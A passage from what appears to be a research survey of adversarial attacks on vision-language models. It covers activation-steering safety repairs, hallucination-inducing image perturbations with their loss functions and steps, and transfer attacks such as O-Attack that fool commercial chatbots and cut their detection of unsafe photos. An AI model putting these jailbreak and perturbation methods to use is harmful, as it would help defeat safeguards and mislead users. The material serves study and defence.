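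Harm is harder to catch when it appears only in the combination of text and image. Xiao and colleagues tested ShiftDC on SIUO, a benchmark whose texts and images are harmless alone but unsafe together. Their own repair, SRT, starts from the difference in activations between harmful text requests that the model refuses and risky image requests that it answers. They trained this direction to keep its effect on risky requests but not on harmless ones, then added it to the activations just before the layers where refusals form.

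| Model | Unsafe answers on SIUO: none / ShiftDC / SRT | MME: none / ShiftDC / SRT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7% / 42.5% / 19.8% | 2,390 / 2,332 / 2,389 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9% / 57.5% / 23.4% | 2,111 / 1,479 / 2,084 |
| InternVL2-8B | 61.7% / 68.9% / 41.3% | 2,177 / 2,172 / 2,185 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.1% / 69.5% / 31.1% | 2,082 / 1,902 / 2,058 |

ShiftDC helped little on three of the models and made InternVL2 worse. SRT also preserved MM-Vet scores, but its training data included all 217 MM-Vet questions, so only the MME scores are a fair test of whether it harms general performance. Many attacks still succeed with SRT. On one set of harmless texts paired with unsafe images, it reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B from 92.5% to 64.5%.

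Other repairs act in different places. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) changes only the few visual tokens that most resemble known risk categories, and does so in one early layer. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) corrects activations from text and images together, on the grounds that ShiftDC handles only the distortion caused by images.

### Does the position cause the unsafe answer?

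The link that Zou's team found between the shift and successful attacks could be a side effect of something else. A better test is to edit the activations and leave the input alone. Wei and colleagues did this on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Removing half of the shift along their direction lowered attack success on HADES from 84.9% to 46.2%, and removing all of it lowered it to 12.4%. Removing an equal amount along a random direction left attack success at 84.2%. When they instead pushed the activations of refused requests along their direction, the model answered 68–80% of the requests, compared with at most 1.6% after a random push.

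The effect depends on whether the model answers directly or first uses tools to inspect the image. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (2026) studied models that can do either. Adding a safety direction taken from direct answering lowered attack success in that mode from 36.6% to 23.8%, but a direction taken from the tool-using mode had little effect on direct answers.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) ran the most closely controlled test in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*. They built 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that is green in one and red in the other, and asked models whether a request was safe given the image. Another 57 pairs kept the image and changed one word of the request. In three models, a single direction in the activations set the yes-or-no verdict for both kinds of pair. A direction computed from image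 pairs changed the verdicts on text pairs, and one computed from text pairs changed the verdicts on image pairs. Removing the direction in five layers left at most 28% of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts, while removing random directions left at least 92%.

In the same study, models still answered a factual question about the hazard correctly in 61 of the 78 cases where they called an unsafe image safe. In nearly all of these cases, the unsafe image did move the activations towards "unsafe", but only 13–24% as far as when the model judged correctly. Xiao's team found a similar pattern in 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, 63% of which responded to the risky element without treating it as a risk. In Dehghan Tarzjani's test, strengthening attention to the visual tokens that pushed hardest towards "unsafe" recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards.

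However, a yes-or-no verdict is different from a refusal. When the team pushed activations towards "unsafe" during free-form answers, the share of answers that warned of a risk rose from 42–53% to 60–82%, depending on the model. This effect is clear but much weaker than the near-complete control over verdicts.

Researchers also disagree about whether one direction is enough to describe the region. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety for text fits in about 5 directions and safety for images needs at least 50. Their evidence for these numbers is weak. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five text directions lowered refusals by only 5 points. For images, removing 5 directions lowered refusals by 33 points and removing 50 lowered them by 53, but most of that increase also appeared with random directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers text, found that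 different kinds of refusal have distinct directions, though removing one direction built from all of them still suppressed refusals broadly.

Most of these interventions used ordinary harmful pictures, written words or small edits. Wei and colleagues also tested an output attack, which used images optimised to make LLaVA-1.5-7B begin with an agreeable answer. JRS-Rem cut the attack's success rate from 76.1% to 11.3%. Wei and colleagues did not test images moved into the encoder's harmful region, as in Jailbreak in Pieces, so it is uncertain whether JRS-Rem would stop those.

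## How are hallucinated objects and relations induced?

A vision-language model hallucinates when it describes something that the image does not show. It may invent an object, such as a cup on an empty table, or get an attribute or a relation wrong, such as a car's colour or which of two people is holding the umbrella. Models make these errors without any attacker, partly because they learn from training data which things tend to appear together. They hallucinate relations more often than objects. *Geo3R* (2026) cites a test in which LLaVA-1.5 had a hallucination rate of 24.8% for relations and 12.4% for objects. *When Relations Break* (2026) reports that random noise and rotation also affect how models handle relations.

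An induced hallucination is an error that an attacker causes, here by altering the image, though a backdoored encoder can have the same effect. In a false match, the model interprets the whole image as something else, so if a dog photo matches "a bridge", the model no longer recognizes the dog. After an induced hallucination, the caption may still mention the dog but add a frisbee that isn't in the photo.

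### Counting invented objects

The oldest common measure is CHAIR, which *RelCheck* (2026) describes as the fraction of mentioned objects that are absent from an image's annotations:

$$\text{CHAIR}=\frac{\text{invented objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

Suppose annotators have listed a person, a table, a bowl and a chair in a photo, and a model writes, "A man at a table holds a bowl, with a cup and a spoon beside him." Two of the caption's five objects, the cup and the spoon, are not in the photo, so the CHAIR score is 2/5, or 40%. A second version of CHAIR gives the share of captions with at least one invented object.

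CHAIR does not penalize the model for leaving out the chair, nor does it penalize the false "holds" if the bowl is actually standing on the table. Mentioning the chair would lower the score to 2/6, or 33%, with the same two invented objects. CHAIR also covers only the 80 kinds of object annotated in MSCOCO.

POPE uses yes-or-no questions instead, such as "Is there a cup in the image?" In its hardest version, the absent objects are those that most often appear with the objects in the photo, according to *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). For the same photo, the questions might cover the person, table and bowl, plus an absent cup, spoon and fork. A model that answers "yes" to everything except the fork gets four of six right, or 67%. This version is called "adversarial", although its images are unaltered.

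### Mirage in the Eyes: loosening the answer from the image

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, attention weights that add up to 1 set how much the model draws on each earlier token, including the visual tokens. An attention sink is a token that takes a disproportionately large share of this weight. If a comma takes 0.6, for example, only 0.4 is left for the image, the question and the rest of the answer.

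In *Mirage in the Eyes* (USENIX Security 2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied attention sinks that form partway through an answer. In LLaVA-1.5's answers, up to 73.5% of these sinks were tokens with little meaning, such as punctuation marks and articles. By CLIP's measure, the text after a sink matched the image less well than the text before it. They trace this to training examples whose answers first describe the picture and then add summaries and guesses. In their account, the sink holds a partial summary of the image and question, and the model relies on that summary for the rest of the answer.

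The evidence for this account is mostly correlational. Sinks are also not always harmful. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists some methods that reduce hallucination by moving attention away from sinks and others that reduce it by preserving the sinks.

The attack tries to create sinks, and the attacker does not have to choose a false caption. It repeats four steps 30 times:

1. The model describes the current version of the image.
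2. The attacker averages the internal vectors of all the image and question tokens at a late layer, then finds the answer token whose vector is most similar to that average. This token is the candidate sink.
3. The attacker computes a loss that falls as later tokens pay more attention to the candidate and as the candidate's vector becomes more similar to the average.
4. The attacker changes the pixels slightly to lower the loss, staying within the budget.

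With $h_s$ for the candidate's vector and $\bar h$ for the average, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{attention}}+\max\big(0,\ \sigma-\cos(h_s,\bar h)\big)$$

The second term stops counting once the similarity reaches σ, because the team wants the sink to hold an incomplete summary.

This loss depends on the attention between words of the answer and on the internal vector of one of those words, which exist only once the language model starts generating the answer. The attacker therefore optimises how strongly the answer depends on the image, without setting a target for the encoder's embedding. This requires gradients through the language model as well as the encoder.

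The encoder still matters, because the perturbation has to pass through it. When images built on one open model were tested on another, the share of hallucinated words rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points if the two models had the same type of image encoder and by 4.3 points if they did not.

The main tests covered four open models. GPT-4 compared each sentence of a description with human annotations of the image. The table shows the share of words that belonged to hallucinated content and includes results for random noise of the same strength for comparison.

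| Model | Unaltered images | Random noise (8/255) | Attack (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 64.9% | 66.8% | 69.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 71.7% | 69.0% | 75.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 62.8% | 62.8% | 68.0% |
| Shikra | 53.2% | 52.8% | 59.1% |

The attack added between 3 and 6 percentage points to rates that were already above 50%. The paper highlights a post-attack rate of 75.7% for LLaVA-1.5 at 5/255, but this is only 4 points above the rate for unaltered images. Random noise was sometimes nearly as effective. At 5/255, it raised InstructBLIP's rate by 5.3 points, compared with 5.9 for the attack.

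The decoding method affected LLaVA-1.5's rate more than the attack did. The figures in the table come from beam search, which keeps several possible continuations and chooses the most probable overall. With greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, LLaVA-1.5's rate on unaltered images was only 48.1%. At 8/255, the attack added more with greedy decoding than with beam search on LLaVA-1.5 (7.7 points) and Shikra (10.4), but less on InstructBLIP (0.9) and MiniGPT-4 (3.4).

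The attack raised the share of hallucinated words by 3.4 percentage points on GPT-4o mini and 5.3 on Gemini 1.5 Flash, two commercial models from 2024. It reliably adds errors on the open models, but its effect is modest, and the models were already unreliable without it.

### Leaving out an object that is there

An attacker may instead want the model to miss something. Daw, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding-in-Plain-Sight (HiPS) Attack on CLIP for Targetted Object Removal from Images*, did this with CLIP's encoders alone. To hide object *j* and keep the others, their attack maximises

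$$-\lambda_1\cos\big(f(x+\delta),g(t_j)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_{i\ne j}\cos\big(f(x+\delta),g(t_i)\big)$$

where $t_i$ is the name of object *i*. The first term pushes the image's embedding away from the name of the hidden object, and the second pulls it towards the names of the rest.

The team tested the attack on ClipCap using 50 MSCOCO photos, each with two main objects. They counted an attack as successful if the caption left out one object and kept the other.

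| Terms used | Hidden object left out | Other object kept | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| Only the first | 90% | 78% | 72% |
| Only the second | 76% | 100% | 76% |

The test was small and used simple scenes. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that its measures also did not count any new objects in the captions.

Attacks that hide an object often make the model hallucinate new ones as a side effect. In *Do Not Leave a Gap*, Guesmi and Shafique (2026) argue that this happens because weakening an object's visual tokens leaves a gap, which the language model fills with a plausible guess. Their attack instead makes the object's tokens resemble the background. It matches their average and spread to those of the background tokens, makes each one close to a weighted mix of background tokens, and keeps the background unchanged.

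An object counted as hallucinated if it was new to the caption and a separate detector could not find it in the image. By this measure, the new attack caused up to three times less hallucination than attacks that suppress attention to the object. It also preserved up to 86% of the other objects. The result fits the gap explanation, but the new attack also explicitly protects the background, which could account for some of the improvement.

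### Choosing what the model invents

In the attack from *Mirage in the Eyes*, the attacker cannot choose which errors appear. In one example, the model's output described a man eating cereal as a woman holding the cereal box. Other attacks aim for a particular error.

Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, make a model report a chosen object that is absent. They start from a photo's CLIP embedding $c_0$ and look for a new embedding *c* that minimises

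$$-\log p(\text{"yes"}\mid c)+\lambda_1\cos\big(c,g(t)\big)+\lambda_2\|c-c_0\|^2$$

The first term makes the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it sees the object *t*. The second keeps the embedding away from the object's name, whereas a false match brings them closer. The third keeps it near the original photo. An image generator then turns *c* into a picture, and the team discards it if an object detector finds the object.

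Across ten kinds of object, GHOST made Qwen2.5-VL report an absent object in 29.9% of photos, LLaVA-v1.6 in 28.1% and GLM-4.1V-Thinking in 32.4%. Each model had correctly answered that the object was absent before the photos were changed. GHOST doesn't limit how much it changes the pixels, and its changes are visible. In one picture, the stem of a banana came to resemble the edge of a knife, and several models reported a knife. People who looked at the changed pictures said the object was absent in 86–89% of their responses, so some of the successes may be pictures that are ambiguous.

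The same method also worked 32.2% of the time on attributes and relations, such as whether a vase is transparent or a boat is near the shore. However, the test covered only five statements, and no detector checked that they were still false.

V-Attack makes a model mistake one object for another while changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its range. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *V-Attack* that patch vectors are poor targets because each has absorbed information from the whole image. They instead use the "value" vectors, which carry what each patch passes on to the others and stay closer to the patch's own content. To make the model mistake a banana for an apple, the attack finds the value vectors that best match "banana" and moves only those away from "banana" and towards "apple".

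An automatic judge gave 1 point for a full swap, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for none. On 300 MSCOCO photos, V-Attack averaged 0.57 for captions and 0.56 for answers to questions across four models it was not built on. The best earlier attack scored 0.45 and 0.41. Because partial swaps count, these scores are not the share of photos on which the swap fully worked. Control gets harder with more objects. Nie and colleagues cite a success rate below 10% for an earlier method that had to change three concepts at once.

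Output attacks allow finer control, since the attacker can choose the exact words. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an attacker with full access to four open models made them produce a preset sentence in 78–100% of trials, depending on the model and prompt. But success depends heavily on the question. In *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the same attack on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 85.6% of the time with the question used to build the image, 15.0% with similar questions and 0.3% with questions unrelated to the image. The paper's own attack also increases attention to the visual tokens and reduces attention to the question, which raised success to 79.0% with similar questions and 66.2% with unrelated ones. It strengthens the altered image's influence on the answer, unlike *Mirage in the Eyes*, which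 weakens the image's influence.

Making a model worse at recognizing relations in general is much easier than making it report a particular false one. Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, used only the encoder for their attack. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, they pushed an image's patch vectors away from their original values, then asked the model about both objects and relations in that image. They compared how far accuracy fell on each type of question. For example, if object accuracy fell from 80% to 70% and relation accuracy from 70% to 50%, the difference between the two drops would be 10 points.

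Across six models and four sets of questions, relation accuracy often fell further, although the pattern varied. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 still answered correctly that a photo contained no cherries or peaches, but wrongly denied that a biscuit was to the left of a banana. An attacker can therefore cause relation errors without accessing the language model. However, this attack does not control which relation changes, and many of the errors may be denials of true relations, as with the biscuit, rather than claims of false ones.

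### Do methods against ordinary hallucination also stop attacks?

Methods for reducing hallucination help less against attacks than on ordinary images. Wang and colleagues tested five in *Mirage in the Eyes*. OPERA penalises sink-like attention patterns while the model writes. VCD compares the model's predictions for the image and a distorted copy, to reduce guesses based on language alone. "Less is more" trains the model to stop earlier, and LRV-Instruction trains it on examples with false premises. LURE uses a second model to correct the answer. The table gives the share of hallucinated words.

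| Model and method | Unaltered images | Attack (8/255) | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, no method | 71.7% | 75.1% | 3.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, OPERA | 51.9% | 58.2% | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VCD | 53.6% | 65.0% | 11.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Less is more | 45.8% | 54.1% | 8.3 |
| MiniGPT-4, no method | 62.8% | 68.0% | 5.2 |
| MiniGPT-4, OPERA | 45.8% | 61.8% | 16.0 |
| MiniGPT-4, LRV-Instruction | 70.8% | 75.5% | 4.7 |
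| MiniGPT-4, LURE | 53.5% | 67.9% | 14.3 |

The attack raised hallucination under every defence, usually by more than it did with no defence. The team's conclusion that the attack brings hallucination back to the undefended level is too strong for LLaVA-1.5. OPERA gives the fairest comparison because it uses beam search, as the undefended tests do. On LLaVA-1.5, OPERA still kept the rate 17 points lower under attack. On MiniGPT-4, its advantage shrank from 17 points to 6. The team suggests that OPERA detects the sinks that form naturally but not all of those that an attacker creates.

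Ending the answer just before a sink appears reduced hallucination, but attacked images still caused more of it than unaltered images. Answers became 45% shorter on average, and their quality scores fell by 64%.

Methods that correct hallucinations after the fact have a similar weakness. According to *Hydra* (2025), existing ones follow a fixed sequence of checks that cannot adapt to manipulated images. LURE's 14-point rise is consistent with this explanation.

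Attack techniques can also reduce ordinary hallucination. *Poison as Cure* (2025) optimises faint image noise so that a model's answers follow the picture more closely. Yazdan Parast and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on GHOST pictures, together with generated pictures that did contain the objects. The model's POPE score rose from 88.7 to 93.2, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 3.0% to 2.6%. Both results measure ordinary hallucination, so they do not show whether the retrained model would resist a new attack.

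## Do attacks built on open encoders work on closed commercial models?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the encoders in their chatbots, so outside attackers usually build their images using open surrogate encoders, mostly versions of CLIP. Such images fooled Amazon's closed Titan encoder only 3% of the time when attackers did not query it, but newer transfer attacks do much better on chatbots. One from 2026 made GPT-5.4 describe a scene of the attacker's choosing in 77% of tests.

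These attacks start from a source image and a target image, such as a photo of a butterfly and a photo of a man asleep among cats. The attacker alters the butterfly photo, usually within a budget of 16/255, so that a chatbot describes the man and the cats. To score the attempt, researchers ask the chatbot to describe both the altered photo and the target photo. A second language model, the judge, rates how similar the two descriptions are on a scale from 0 to 1. Success here means a rating above 0.5 unless another threshold is given.

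### How transfer attacks developed

All the attacks in the table pull an image towards a target in the embedding spaces of surrogate models. The descriptions of AnyAttack, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack follow the overview in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Attack | Year | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 2023 | Uses a target image instead of a target text |
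| AnyAttack | 2025 | Trains a network to produce a perturbation for any target image |
| M-Attack | 2025 | Crops the altered image at random in every step and matches the crop to the target |
| FOA-Attack | 2025 | Also matches groups of patch vectors |
| M-Attack-V2 | 2026 | Uses several crops per step and additional targets |
| MPCAttack | 2026 | Combines CLIP with surrogates trained in other ways |
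| FRA-Attack | 2026 | Constrains the matching and the gradients according to how coarse or fine their patterns are |

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which introduced FRA-Attack, counts M-Attack-V2 among the strongest earlier methods.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that when earlier attacks failed, their perturbations were spread almost evenly over the image and had little recognisable structure. Gemini 2.0 often detected that something was wrong with the failed images, and 45–76% of its answers to them were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". M-Attack addresses this weakness by matching a different random crop in each step, so that many parts of the image have to carry some of the target's content.

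Li and colleagues also compared this with matching the whole image to the whole target. Whole-image matching brought the embeddings closest together on the surrogates but had the lowest success rate on commercial models. An attacker who judged methods only by similarity on the surrogates would therefore choose the least effective one.

The choice of surrogate also affects which chatbots an image fools. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), the paper that introduced FOA-Attack, tested AttackVLM with each of three versions of CLIP as the surrogate. Images built on the largest version succeeded 39.7% of the time on GPT-4o but 0.3% on Claude 3.5. Images built on a smaller version succeeded 5.3% of the time on GPT-4o and 4.8% on Claude 3.5.

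M-Attack uses all three versions at once, and the same pattern appears when one is left out. At a threshold of 0.3, dropping the largest lowered success on GPT-4o from 95% to 66%, and dropping the smaller one lowered success on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%. A natural explanation is that each version resembles some companies' encoders more than others', but nobody outside the companies can check this directly.

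### Image–text alignment in several late layers

Most earlier attacks use only the surrogate's final layer, because that is where CLIP's training compares images with captions. In a September 2026 paper, Nie and colleagues looked for useful information in the preceding layers.

Vectors from different layers or models are hard to compare directly, because they can differ in length and their individual numbers need not mean the same thing. The team used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how each layer arranges a set of inputs. To calculate it, take one layer's vectors for *n* inputs as the rows of a matrix *X*, and another layer's vectors for the same inputs as the rows of *Y*. After subtracting each matrix's average row,

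$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose each layer produces only one number per input, and the first layer's centred values for a dog, a cat and a bridge are −1, −1 and 2. A second layer with the values −2, −2 and 4 has the same arrangement at twice the scale, so its CKA with the first layer is 1. A third layer with the values −1, 2 and −1 puts the dog with the bridge instead of the cat. Its dot product with the first layer is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, so their CKA is 9 / (6 × 6) = 0.25.

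When images are compared with text, one matrix has rows from photos and the other has rows from their captions. A high score means that the captions are arranged relative to one another much as the photos are. This score differs from the cosine similarity of a photo and its caption in that the modality gap does not lower it, because the calculation subtracts the averages.

Nie and colleagues measured CKA in the last five layers of two versions of CLIP and two open chatbots, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5, using 1,000 captioned photos. In CLIP, images and text were aligned over a continuous block of late layers, and some pairs of earlier layers scored at least as high as the final pair. Surrogates and chatbots were also sometimes more alike in layers just before the final ones, as with the larger CLIP and InternVL-3.5.

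CKA requires a model's internal vectors, so the team could not measure how closely CLIP resembles GPT-5.4 or Claude. They also note in their mathematical analysis that high CKA alone does not guarantee that an attack will transfer. For closed models, the evidence must come from the attack's success rate.

### O-Attack and its results

The attack that the team built on this finding, O-Attack, matches the altered image to the target in several late layers at once. For each surrogate and each random crop, it computes two scores. The visual score is the altered image's similarity to the target image. The text score is its similarity to a caption of the target minus its similarity to a caption of the source. The attack then maximises

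$$\mu_v-\lambda_v\sigma_v^2+\alpha\,(\mu_t-\lambda_t\sigma_t^2)$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each score over all surrogates and crops, and α and the two λs are weights. The variance terms penalise images that work well on one surrogate and badly on another. Visual scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 on three surrogates have the same mean as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, but the second set has a variance of 0.06 and is more likely to depend on a quirk of the first surrogate. O-Attack also switches off random parts of the surrogates during optimisation, so that the perturbation cannot rely on any one of them.

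The table shows success rates on the ten models the paper calls "frontier commercial". M-Attack and O-Attack used the same three versions of CLIP.

| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 46.5% | 43.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 66.7% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 79.6% | 66.3% | 85.7% |
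| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 77.9% | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 51.4% | 45.5% | 64.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 83.0% | 81.6% | 84.7% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 59.8% | 53.6% | 62.3% |
| Step 3.7 | 17.0% | 46.3% | 47.2% | 70.6% |
| Average | 36.2% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 77.1% |

At least four of these commercial models, Qwen, Kimi, GLM and MiMo, are not closed, because their developers publish the weights. O-Attack did no worse on the closed models, averaging 81% on GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The paper gives the Grok version as 4.3 in its main results but 4.1 in its list of models.

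O-Attack's advantage over the best earlier attack varies widely by model. It gained 31 percentage points on GPT-5.4 and 23 on Step 3.7, but less than 3 on GLM-4.6V and MiMo V2.5. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite was the most resistant of the 24 models tested, with an attack success rate of 49.2%. In several published examples, Seed's outputs described the altered picture as "distorted" or "edited" but still named the target's contents.

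The late layers account for only part of the improvement. On six of the models, M-Attack averaged 39.7%. A version of O-Attack that used the mean-and-variance objective, without the late layers or the text score, averaged 59.8%. Adding the text score raised this to 60.7%, and adding the late image layers raised it to 71.2%. Switching off random parts of the surrogates completed the attack and brought the average to 81.4%. The partial versions scored whole percentages on every model, so their results probably come from about 100 images each, compared with 1,000 for the full attack.

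A smaller perturbation budget weakens the attack. On the same six models, average success fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. At 8/255, O-Attack succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-5.4, 40% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 25% on Kimi K2.5. M-Attack averaged 12.2% at that budget. Building each image took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

On unsafe photos, O-Attack cut the average detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

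### What a score above 0.5 means

The judge's instructions are to look for the same main subject and ignore differences in wording and minor details. A score of 0.5–0.7 means the same subject with missing details or a different perspective, and 0.3–0.5 means the same general theme. An attack can therefore succeed even if the chatbot gets much of the target scene wrong.

In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the source image showed a motorboat and the target image showed a group of sheep in a field. Most models' answers included sheep, but in a red truck, a trailer or a speedboat. Such answers mix the two images, and the judge has to decide whether the shared subject is enough to count as a match.

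The threshold has a large effect. The FOA-Attack paper reports success on GPT-4o at several levels:

| Rating required | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 94.8% |
| 0.5 | 60.3% | 75.1% |
| 0.7 | 38.8% | 57.9% |
| 0.9 | 4.7% | 11.2% |

The judge also seems to give some scores more often than others, so a small change in the threshold can leave the success rate unchanged or shift it a great deal. When Li and colleagues tested M-Attack on 1,000 images, its success rate on GPT-4o was exactly the same at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5, but 25 points higher at 0.3.

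The same paper also used a stricter measure, based on keywords instead of similarity ratings. The team labelled each of 100 target images with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and counted how many appeared in GPT-4o's description of the attacked image, allowing for synonyms. For M-Attack, at least one keyword matched in 82% of cases, at least half in 54%, and all of them in 13%.

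There is little sign that the judge counts ineffective attacks as successes. COA, the weakest attack in Nie and colleagues' tests, succeeded on only 0.6% of images on average, so the judge must rarely have rated unrelated scenes above 0.5. The team also measured accuracy on questions about the source image, which requires no similarity rating. On six models, O-Attack reduced this accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. This confirms that the models stopped recognizing the original content, but it does not show that they recognized the target instead.

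How researchers run an older attack can affect its reported success rate even more than the threshold does. For AttackVLM built on the largest CLIP, Li and colleagues report a success rate of 2% on GPT-4o at a threshold of 0.3. The FOA-Attack paper reports 69.9% for the same attack, surrogate, target and threshold. Neither paper explains the gap, which makes M-Attack's improvement over AttackVLM look very large in the first paper and moderate in the second.

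### Why M-Attack's 95% became 29%

Li and colleagues reported success rates of over 90% on models from 2024 and 2025, including 95% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 94% on o1. Nie and colleagues measured 29.1% for the same attack on GPT-5.4. About half of the difference comes from how the two teams tested the attack, so the drop overstates the gain in robustness.

| Target | Number of images | Threshold | M-Attack's success |
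|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0.3 | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 1,000 | 0.3 | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1,000 | 0.5 | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 29.1% |

The larger set of images accounts for 8 points of the fall, and the stricter threshold accounts for 25. The remaining 32 points reflect the change of model and any other differences between the two studies.

Not all companies' models became harder to fool. All results in the next table use M-Attack with the same three surrogates and a threshold of 0.5. The older results come from the FOA-Attack paper and the newer ones from Nie and colleagues.

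| Company | Older models | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 60.3%, GPT-4.1 60.8% | GPT-5.4 29.1% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 44.8% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 38.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 6.0%, Claude 3.7 8.9% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 42.8% |

Claude went from very resistant to the easiest of the three to fool. Anthropic may have changed its image encoder or how it prepares images, but these tests cannot show why. An attack's failure on one version of a model seems to be poor evidence that it will fail on the next.

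Results from different laboratories also disagree, even for the same attack on the same model. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested several of the same attacks with a shared set of five surrogates. They measured 21.9% for M-Attack on GPT-5.4, 7 points lower than Nie's team, and 50.6% for M-Attack-V2 on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 16 points lower.

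Their own attack, IAU-FOA, extends FOA-Attack in two main ways. It varies the altered image's brightness and colour balance during optimisation, and it no longer requires every group of patches to have a match in the target. It succeeded 67.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, 74.4% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 78.9% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. O-Attack's rates on those models were 2 to 10 points higher. The two laboratories' figures for identical attacks differ by more than that, so it is unclear which attack is stronger.

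### Newer models and longer reasoning

In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested IAU-FOA on five models, the most recent targets in these studies. It succeeded 81.2% of the time on Gemini 3.7 Flash and 75.6% on Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's models were again the most resistant, with success rates of 55.7–61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6. Across the five models, IAU-FOA averaged 66.7% and MPCAttack 45.2%. IAU-FOA averaged 75.0% on six slightly older commercial models.

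In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) try to predict which parts of an image most affect a closed model's output. Their attack, VISTA, covers regions of the image one after another and records how a chatbot's description changes. It then concentrates the perturbation on the regions that change the description most. When an open chatbot supplied the descriptions and VISTA made no queries to the target, it succeeded up to 93% of the time on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With queries to the target, the best rate was 97%. These are best cases, so they aren't comparable with the averages for O-Attack or IAU-FOA.

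Both papers appeared in October 2026, but neither they nor the O-Attack paper tested a model released since September. Claude's results changed sharply between versions, so the same rates may not apply to newer models.

Nie and colleagues tested whether reasoning for longer helps GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 notice that an image makes no sense. Across five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high, more effort did not consistently lower the attack success rate. For O-Attack on GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort. This rise could easily be chance if the test used around 100 images, so the claim that reasoning can amplify the attack is less well supported than the finding that it did not reliably protect the models.

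Earlier tests on smaller sets of images gave similar results. FOA-Attack succeeded on 16% of images with the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 and 15.8% with the ordinary version. For Gemini 2.0, the rates were 57% with reasoning and 53.4% without. Li and colleagues suggest that the rates are close because the two versions share the same vision components and reasoning takes place in text. If the encoder represents a butterfly as a man with cats, the model reasons about a man with cats.

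### Why image jailbreaks failed to transfer

In apparent contrast, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) found almost no transfer between more than 40 open models. The paper used an output attack, aimed at a set of harmful responses, to create images meant to make a model give harmful answers to a wide range of requests.

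Every jailbreak image worked on the model it was built on, usually within 500 optimization steps, but hardly any worked on another model. Whether the two models shared an image encoder or a language model made no difference. Images built on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none of the others.

The team then attacked one model and tested the images on three nearly identical ones, which had the same starting components but additional training data. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and useful the answers were. The rating on those three models rose from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. An attack image also lost most of its effect on later versions of the same model as training continued.

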